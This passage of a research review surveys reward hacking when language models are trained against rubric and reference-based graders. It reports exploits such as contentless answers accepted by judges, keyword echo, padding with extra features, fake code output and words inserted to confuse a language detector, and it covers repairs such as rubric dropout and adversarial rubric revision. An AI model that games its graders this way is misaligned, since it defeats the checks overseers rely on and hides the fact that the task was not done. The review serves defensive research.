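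Verifier errors may explain some of the remainder. On nearly half of all physician criteria, a judge from the same family as the verifier passed the trained policy's answer, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the reported scores, failed it. Before training, this happened on about a quarter. This experiment therefore isolates rubric faults less cleanly than the one with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Are rubric-free judges the right standard?

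Mahmoud and colleagues still told their rubric-free judges what to value. Their prompt named the five dimensions in the table, two of which, conciseness and relevance, directly penalize padding. The scale for factual correctness counted errors. One or two earned a 5 and five or more earned a 1, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would score lower. The prompt also told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but different ones might have produced a different winner.

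In Ryu and colleagues' comparisons, win rates could depend heavily on the judge's prompt. They used Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt for their main comparisons, then rejudged some of their policies with another published prompt. One policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both policies had trained on rewards that included a measure of precision. Ryu and colleagues didn't rejudge the policies trained on ordinary rubric scores, so it's unclear whether the untrained model would still have beaten them.

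Whether training appears to have lowered quality can depend on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. Both judges preferred the trained models in dialogue and creative writing.

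The evidence for a real decline is therefore much stronger in medicine than in science. The medical result appeared with several rubric-free judges and with criteria that physicians had written for a different purpose, although a language model applied those criteria too. None of these studies had doctors or patients compare the models' answers from before and after training. That comparison would be the best way to tell whether the extra completeness was worth the extra length and errors.

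### A test that nearly every rubric failed

Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a model writes both the tasks and the rubrics, and tested each rubric before training on it. An adversary that could see the rubric tried to score as high as possible while leaving out anything that required knowledge or reasoning. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A judge scored both answers, and the rubric passed only if the honest one scored at least 0.20 higher, where 1 is full marks. Nearly 99% of the question-rubric pairs failed.

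Because the test requires a lead, a rubric fails even if the honest answer scores slightly higher. But this strictness had little effect on the result. In one training run, the adversary beat 2,796 rubrics, and the honest answer scored higher on only 0.1% of them. The adversary's average lead was 0.43.

Seeing the rubric probably mattered more. Most of the rubrics started with only two to four positive criteria, so an honest answer could lose a large share of the marks by leaving out one expected point (0.33 with three equally weighted criteria). A student who explained fermentation well but didn't think to mention gluten would score lower than one who had read the mark scheme and wrote vaguely about everything on it. The 99% figure therefore shows how easily a writer with the rubric can exploit it, if the adversary really did withhold its knowledge. Because the policy doesn't see the rubrics,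 the figure doesn't mean that 99% of them would ruin a training run.

Dai and colleagues blame criteria that begin with phrases like "mentions that," which a keyword can satisfy. One rubric for a teaching summary on adolescent collarbone injuries gave credit for broad statements about injury patterns and bone growth. An answer that left out what can happen when doctors miss a backward displacement scored 1.00, while a better answer scored 0.47. The repaired rubric required a specific consequence, such as pressure on structures in the chest. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training begins.

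### A taxonomy of exploits

Dai and colleagues also collected exploits that arose during training, when the policy wrote several answers to each task without seeing the rubric. They counted an exploit when the answer with the highest rubric score lost to one that scored at least 0.15 lower in a comparison made without the rubric. GPT-5.5 then sorted 12,147 of these cases into categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
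|---|---|---|
| Missed negatives: no criterion penalizes the answer's errors | 33% | A report treats an entire market as one firm's revenue and recommends immediate entry, but scores 0.68 against 0.32 for a better report. |
| Ambiguous rubrics: the wording allows a weak or a strict reading | 29% | Two interchangeable medical notes score 1.00 and 0.68 because one uses the criterion's term and the other a synonym. |
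| Incorrect pair: the answer that won the rubric-free comparison isn't better | 17% | The preferred tax answer uses a wrong threshold, while the supposed exploit calculates the figures correctly. |
| Faulty answer key: a criterion is wrong, outdated or too narrow | 14% | A criterion uses an old tax rate, so an answer with the current rate loses marks. |
| Fabricated citations: the judge can't verify the evidence a criterion asks for | 6% | An answer that invents studies scores 0.69, while one that correctly reports that no trials exist scores 0.14. |
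| Missed positives: no criterion rewards something the task needs | 1% | An answer gives the background facts and gets full marks, while the decision in a better answer earns nothing. |

The synonym example is a false negative caused by wording, much like reference anchoring. The outdated tax rate causes the same kind of loss as a wrong answer key, even though the grader uses a rubric.

The first two categories, missed negatives and ambiguous rubrics, cover 62% of the cases, but the division between them is uncertain. GPT-5.5 had to choose the first category that applied from a fixed list, and missed negatives came before ambiguous rubrics. In about two-thirds of the cases in either category, it named the other as its second choice. A typical exploit combined an error that no criterion penalized with a generous reading of a criterion that the answer barely met.

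These results support Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics omit penalties more often than required content. They also help explain why raising the weights of absence-based criteria did so little, because the negative criteria in Dai and colleagues' rubrics covered only the errors that the rubric writer had anticipated. But the shares describe only cases where the rubric and the rubric-free judge disagreed, so they don't measure how often a policy exploits rubrics. They also come from short rubrics, while the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified averaged about 26 criteria.

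The incorrect pairs are also evidence about rubric-free judging. GPT-5.5 judged the rubric's ranking defensible in 17% of the disagreements, with 12% for medical tasks and 24% for legal, financial, scientific and consulting ones. According to Dai and colleagues, the rubric-free judge tended to favor longer or tidier answers and couldn't check statutes, thresholds or arithmetic. The share of faulty answer keys also varied by field, from 9% of the medical cases to 32% for scientific and business reports, where the rubrics often consisted of numbers the model had calculated but never checked.

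### Rubrics for unanswerable questions

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether model-written rubrics reward honesty when the evidence can't settle the question. Each of their 169 tasks has a small set of documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents don't support. A model writes a rubric from these, and an attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score highly. A judge scores the attacker's answer against a prepared honest answer, and another model checks the attacker's answer against a list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer is dishonest and scores at least as high as the honest one.

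One task asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials testing whether it prevents infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that the absence of trials implied that probability. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents didn't support any estimate, scored 36. The judge followed the rubric, so a more accurate judge would have made the same mistake.

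Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics from the best of 11 models and 26% of those from the worst. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three earlier models had failed them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. On those 45 tasks, the attacker never exploited rubrics written from the lists of permitted and forbidden claims. This shows that better rubrics were possible, but it doesn't independently prove that those rubrics were right, because the checker used the same lists.

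The exploitation rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that decided whether the attacker's answers were dishonest. The rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol.

In the same set, the attacker's answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 44 of the 45 tasks. A writer who has read the rubric can evidently match an honest answer's score easily, which helps explain why almost every rubric failed Dai and colleagues' test. Qin and colleagues report lower rates largely because they also require a checker to find the attacker's answer dishonest.

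More specific rubrics weren't always safer. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging was exploited on 64% of the hard tasks, and the more specific rubrics written by seven of the 11 models were exploited more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a criterion such as "state the threshold" exactly which unsupported claim to make. The other four models' rubrics were exploited less often than the generic one, so specific criteria don't have to cause this problem.

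The rubrics were useful when there was no attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer for each task. The selected answer was dishonest in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for an answer picked at random. All the failures were on the five tasks where none of the answers was honest. But choosing among five answers optimizes against a rubric far less than a training run does.

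## Training against reference-matching graders

A short answer gives a grader only one thing to check, which removes many of the gaps that an incomplete rubric leaves. The best reference-based checkers are also accurate on ordinary answers, but they don't always stay accurate when a model is trained against them.

### An accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. In one run, only the rule-based Math-Verify library graded the answers. In others, a language model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. These models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no special training as a verifier, and a version of it that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for verification. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers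 that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

At each checkpoint, GPT-4o separately graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. Its verdicts never served as the reward.

| Verifier | Best average on six benchmarks | Reward compared with GPT-4o's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | – |
| Rules only | 55.0 | Close throughout |
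| Rules, then the untrained model | 57.3 | Close throughout |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned model | 55.6 | Diverged after about 450 iterations |

In the last run, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers got much worse and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write answers with no mathematical content, and the fine-tuned verifier accepted them. The table doesn't show this collapse because it gives only each run's best checkpoint.

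Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on a range of verifiers. The untrained model accepted many of them too, although no policy had exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the model's weaknesses. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of only 1.2%. But in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained against the same model, with reference answers, collapsed into giving answers without content. The 13 kinds didn't include answers like these, so a low acceptance rate on known tricks is weak evidence that a verifier will reject others.

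xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the tricks. When it served as the verifier in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's and accuracy didn't collapse. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this type, partly because a misleading answer has no reasoning to steer. That may be right, but one run without a collapse is weak evidence of safety. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs collapsed when only the random seed differed.

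### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

Since a policy can exploit only the errors it sometimes triggers, Lyu and colleagues calculate the "exposure" of each pattern before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,\rho^+$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and $\rho^+$ is the judge's false-positive rate on those answers. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and gets credit 60% of the time receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% and gets credit 90% of the time receives about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge has a higher false-positive rate on the second.

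They tested this with seven judges that compare an answer with a reference. Four were small models, including the verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, its base model, and xVerify-0.5B. They used the other three, general-verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only to test whether the method carried over. They measured six of the judges' accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, and it ranged from 0.93 to 0.99.

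The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote any of the 14 patterns under study in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all 19. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each pattern to the policy's fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the most frequent in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. Six of these runs started from policies with only two added patterns, and every prediction for them was right. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and three predictions were right.

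These predictions are good partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers made the patterns' frequencies differ more than tenfold, so frequency was almost certain to matter. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. In ordinary training, a policy may also invent a pattern that nobody has listed.

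Lyu and colleagues' results help explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited the fine-tuned verifier and not the untrained one. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained one in only one of three, although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933). Their policy was also much smaller than Huang and colleagues', so Huang and colleagues' policy probably wasn't too weak to exploit the untrained verifier.

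All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. In a group of eight answers of which a share $q$ gets credit, GRPO gives each credited answer an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly the acceptance rates on hard and easy problems early in training. A trick therefore gets a much larger boost when the policy rarely succeeds without one. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could explain part of the difference.

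### Verifiers with known errors

GPT-4o's verdicts can be wrong too, so the experiments by Huang and colleagues only estimate how far the reward departed from the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true score can be calculated. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's authorization level, and the model has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could work out exactly which features mattered in each case. The true score is F1 over the named features, less penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

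They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact verifier and against versions of it with seven kinds of fault. Before training, the model's true score on unseen programs was 0.731. Where a row shows two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Fault | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | No penalty for extra features | 0.667, 0.639 |
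| Recall only | No penalty for extra features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | A language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |

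The sufficiency verifier checks whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so naming all ten always passes. The policy exploited this by naming extra features, much as it could pass a containment check by listing many guesses. In one late explanation, it named eight features when three were responsible. By the end of the first run, the verifier's average score was 0.940 and the true score was 0.667.

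The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every explanation full credit because nearly all of them stated the right decision. As a result, the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated verifier, which resembles an answer key containing an old fact, gave scores far below the true ones but did no measurable harm. It usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones, which is nearly all that GRPO requires. Wrong references can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that using a model's own mistakes as reference answers lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

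For each verifier, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. After adjusting for steps that taught nothing, they found that verifiers that overrate answers did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of this error as those that underrate them. Underrating can also do harm. The noisy verifiers underrated answers, and the policy trained with 30% noise finished about as badly as those trained with the sufficiency verifier. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The damage ratio in the repeated experiments was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

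The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues are closer to short-answer grading. In one, the verifier accepted any number within a set relative distance of the reference. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer, and the policy stopped improving. The researchers then accepted errors on only one side of the reference. This halved the range of wrong answers that got credit, yet the policies ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. In other runs, the verifier gave credit for a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when "Certainly" got credit, and 0.6% when "python" did. The policy trained with "python" wrote imitation code with made-up output instead of doing the arithmetic.

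### What false negatives cost

Xu and colleagues measured how often a rule-based checker left the policy with nothing to learn from a question because it rejected every correct answer. Early in training, the checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, while language models that regraded the answers did so for only 35%. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the policy's answers.

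Xu and colleagues then had a small trained model, TinyV, recheck the rejected answers during training. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Nearly all of the first gain came from HardVerify-Math, which they built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The average on the other three benchmarks rose only from 49.5 to 49.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 55.3 to 56.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rules were also known to have rejected correct answers to the training questions, so such rejections probably do less harm in ordinary training.

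Huang and colleagues found a similar gain of 2.3 points from adding the untrained model to the rules, and it didn't shrink with more training. On science questions, where the rules miss far more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

As an extreme test of whether policies can get around false negatives, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. An OLMo policy kept using English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both learned more slowly than with a clean verifier.

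False negatives that lower accuracy by a few points do much less harm than the worst false positives, which can make a policy stop answering the questions. The difference is much smaller when both kinds of error are random. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues with the gap $J$ fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

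Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reach the opposite conclusion, that false negatives do more harm. They planted random errors while training two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. Their results barely support the conclusion. The equation they fitted for the larger model predicts that 30% false positives alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points and 30% false negatives alone would raise it by 7.8, a difference of only 0.7 points. For the smaller model, their equation predicts that false positives do more harm to final accuracy. They also ran each setting only once.

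Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, say that their experiments on programming tasks can't settle which error is worse. The experiments do show that random noise can be a misleading model of a real judge. Reversing all the test results for a random 20% of answer groups lowered performance by less than a percentage point on average. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results instead, the policy's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 with the real tests and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model's predictions. These runs don't show which of the smaller model's errors lowered the score.

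False positives are also fairly harmless when the policy doesn't learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted faulty programs, raising the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false positives didn't spread over 800 steps.

### Compared with rubric rewards

Policies trained on rubrics gained much of their undeserved credit from answers that partly met a criterion. This is less likely with a final answer such as a number, which is rarely partly correct. But if the grader is meant to assess the work behind the answer, that work can still meet the requirements in form only. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark where the task was to infer a general rule but the checker tested only the labels the rule should produce. One model listed the labels without finding the rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

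The greater danger with a reference-based judge is that a policy will find a string the judge accepts even though it has nothing to do with the question, and then no longer have to solve anything. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one string without content on 84.7% of Lyu and colleagues' 471 test problems. Rubric judges can have this weakness too, as shown by the policy that claimed its own answers complied, but most of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found occurred only when the answer contained something relevant to the criterion.

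Answers without content are easier to detect than partly met criteria. Lyu and colleagues' simple rules agreed with human labels on all 150 policy outputs they checked. Not all judges accept such answers, either. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of the problems.

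## Tests of remedies

### Asking the grader for evidence

The simplest remedy for undeserved credit is to change only the judge's instructions. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded answers that claimed to satisfy the rubric, they told the judge, Qwen3-32B, to discount such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

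The policy's average score fell by about half. The judge's new verdicts produced about 96% of that drop, and the check on quotations produced the rest. The judge received the warning about claims and the demand for quotations together, so the result doesn't show which lowered the score more.

A quotation proves only that the words are in the answer. In the bread example, a judge could quote "Yeast, fermentation, carbon dioxide" from answer B to support the criterion that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide. An automatic check would find those words in the answer and accept the credit, and only a judge that reads for meaning would reject it.

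For their held-out tests, Wang, Shi and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, a longer prompt that lists several shortcuts, including keyword echo, where an answer repeats a criterion's keywords without the explanation the criterion requires. The judge gives two verdicts on each criterion, an ordinary one and one that discounts shortcuts. It may withdraw credit only when it is highly confident that the answer replaces substance with surface compliance. The results don't show how much credit the judge withdrew for each shortcut, or how often the stricter verdicts were wrong about good answers.

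Strict instructions also can't fix a loose criterion. When Dai and colleagues tested rubrics before training, they gave their judge a similar note. They told it that if a criterion named specific content, it should not give credit for merely addressing the topic, hedging or deferring to a specialist. The adversary still beat nearly every rubric. If a criterion asks only that an answer mention a risk, any answer that mentions the risk meets it, however strict the judge is.

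Wang, Shi and colleagues used the stricter grading to measure exploitation, not as a reward. A policy trained against it might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote. Training with it would also take more compute, because the stricter judge has to write out quotations as well as the true or false verdict on each criterion that their training judge returned.

### Leaving out criteria during training

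In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change the reward instead of the judge. They reason that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step, so they ignore a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be how far answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ lies above the group's average, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the answer's average lead over the group shrinks by the factor $1-f$. This factor is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change which answers training favors on average. The variance of the lead is

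$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer that excels on only one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The argument doesn't apply to an answer that fools the verifier on every criterion, because that answer gets full marks whichever criteria remain.

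They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical or science rubrics, which averaged 27 to 30 criteria per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to separate prompts, from the hard part of HealthBench or from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, in percent. The last column gives the highest score at any point in the run without dropout.

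| Field and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

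Dropout slowed the late decline but didn't stop it. The largest science model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Every late average with dropout is below the best score without it. Stopping training at the right time would have worked better, but finding that time requires a stronger judge, and Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout needs no extra judging because the verifier already grades all the criteria in one call.

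The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, disappeared in a second run with the same settings, which averaged 23.1, just below the 23.2 without dropout. Nearly all the other figures come from single runs, so most of the medical gains could be due to chance. The science gains of 5 to 7 points are more convincing.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that ask for nearly the same thing. If a method drops each of two such criteria half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time, so the shortcut is still usually rewarded. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. This beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six of their comparisons. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model they trained twice, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

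These tests used rubrics from other sources and a stronger judge, so they are reasonable evidence that dropout reduces undeserved credit. For the largest science model, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The tests provide little evidence about quality that rubrics leave out. Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't penalize an error that the rubric doesn't cover.

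### Repairing rubrics by attacking them

In Dai and colleagues' system, when an adversary beats a rubric, a model rewrites the task and rubric together, and the adversary attacks again. The system keeps the rewrite if it reduces the adversary's lead over the honest answer. The task goes into training after at most two rounds, even if the adversary still wins.

Repairs continue during training. When the answer with the highest rubric score loses to another answer in a comparison made without the rubric, a model proposes up to five new criteria, and the judge applies each one to both answers. A criterion that adds points is kept only if the winning answer meets it and the losing one doesn't, and the reverse applies to criteria that deduct points. One task concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, and the original rubric missed a wrong stroke-risk score and an unjustified drug dose.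 After the repair, the policy's average reward on that task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

The rewrites before training reduced the adversary's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer scored higher than the adversary's on 33% of the repaired tasks, but by the required margin of 0.20 on only 22%. During training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair. Most repaired rubrics were therefore better than the originals, but a writer who could read them could still easily exploit them.

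The main results come from HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. With the full system, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 53.3 and a 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.6. The same models scored 42.4 and 39.2 when trained on tasks and rubrics that a model wrote from fixed instructions.

Most of the smaller model's 10.9-point gain came from another part of the full system, which keeps rewriting the instructions for generating tasks and rubrics based on how training is going. That part alone raised the score to 50.6, so the adversary and its repairs added 2.7 points. Dai and colleagues didn't separate the two effects for the larger model.

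The smaller model's gain was also concentrated in writing tasks, such as discharge summaries. Its score on these rose from 19.9 to 59.0, while its scores on consultation and research tasks rose by only 0.5 each. Dai and colleagues suggest that model-written rubrics for documents tend to reward form, and that repairs replace those criteria with ones about content. This explanation may be incomplete, because the larger model improved by 10 to 15 points on all three kinds of task.

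Success was again measured with rubrics, though not ones the system had written or trained on. GPT-5.5-Chat graded both the training answers and the main test, which could have favored answers adapted to that judge. When GPT-5.4 regraded the test answers, the gains were 11.6 and 11.3 points. On MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice medical test that doesn't need a rubric, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.7%. But that gain was measured against the untrained model, so ordinary training on generated tasks might have achieved the same.

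The method needs a lot of extra judging. Each attack requires two new answers, and the judge votes three times on every criterion for each answer. If a repair follows, the system has to write and grade a new pair.

### Confirming the defect first

A repair can make a rubric worse if the supposed exploit was actually a good answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a check for this in *Rubric Armor*. In their RubricArmor method, an attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it. The answer counts as an exploit only if the verifier gives it full marks and a quality judge that can't see the rubric then confirms that the defect is real and serious.

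Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept if it lowers the flawed answer's score and a reviewer agrees that it preserves the valid criteria. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, and the revision adds the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where the better answer should score higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. Rubrics written directly from the prompt averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the method of Shen and colleagues and 77.1% for RubricArmor. *Chasing the Tail* (2026), which refines criteria by finding what distinguishes excellent answers from other good ones, came closest to RubricArmor at 74.0%.

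Writing a flawed answer and confirming the flaw seems to matter. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate or confirmed defect. The rubrics barely grew, from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so extra criteria can't explain the improvement.

The choice of model to write the rubric can matter more than the repair. On JudgeBench, the repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% for Flash-Lite's rubrics and from 85.4% to 86.3% for GLM-5.1's, so GLM-5.1's first drafts did better than Flash-Lite's repaired rubrics. The comparison didn't include a judge without a rubric, so it can't show whether the repaired rubrics beat holistic grading.

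The training results are more useful for that question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three policies on 2,000 user queries and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares whole answers with those of a reference model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
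| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

A judge without a rubric doesn't share the rubric's omissions, so its verdicts are better evidence of quality than another rubric score. Adjusting for length reduced the lead of the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the method from *Chasing the Tail* over the one trained on direct rubrics from 7.1 points to 1.7. It reduced RubricArmor's lead from 6.8 to 3.4. Part of the apparent benefit of both methods therefore came from a preference for longer answers. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also from the same model family as the verifier, so the two may have shared some errors.

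These runs were probably too short to test whether the repairs prevent exploitation. Three passes through 2,000 queries in batches of 128 come to about 47 updates, whereas in the medical run of Yang, Guo and colleagues, the stronger judge's score didn't peak until about step 240. Training on the unrepaired rubrics also improved win rates in the short runs, so there was little late decline for the repairs to prevent. The experiment shows that training on repaired rubrics can improve a model more than training on unrepaired ones in a short run.

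RubricArmor runs up to seven rounds of model calls for each prompt and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. It stopped early on more than half of the prompts. These calls happen before training, which can then use the finished rubric at every step.

### Repairing reusable rubrics

A rubric meant for many prompts can't list the facts that each answer needs. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) derived such rubrics from pairs of answers with human preferences and then tried to repair them. To find weaknesses, an attacker wrote answers that should score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave at least 7 out of 10 and a separate verifier, which couldn't see the score, confirmed the violation. The verifier was used to check the judge, not to supply a reward.

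A repair model saw examples of the judge's mistakes and chose from a fixed set of rubric edits. It could state what not to reward, cap the score, split a criterion, or replace an abstract term with something a judge could observe. The researchers kept an edit only if it made attacks succeed less often on held-out data without reducing agreement among judges.

These repairs reduced successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%. In the final audit, agreement between judges fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers ignored agreement, successful attacks fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488. The majority of three human annotators agreed with 72.7% of the violations the verifier reported, so the absolute attack rates are uncertain.

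Making the rubrics harder to exploit didn't make them better at predicting human preferences. Accuracy was 65.0% before the repairs and 64.9% after. A different repair, which removed criteria on which the preferred answer didn't reliably score higher, raised accuracy to 68.6%, but attacks still succeeded 43.2% of the time. Even with this repair, the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the rubrics than without them.

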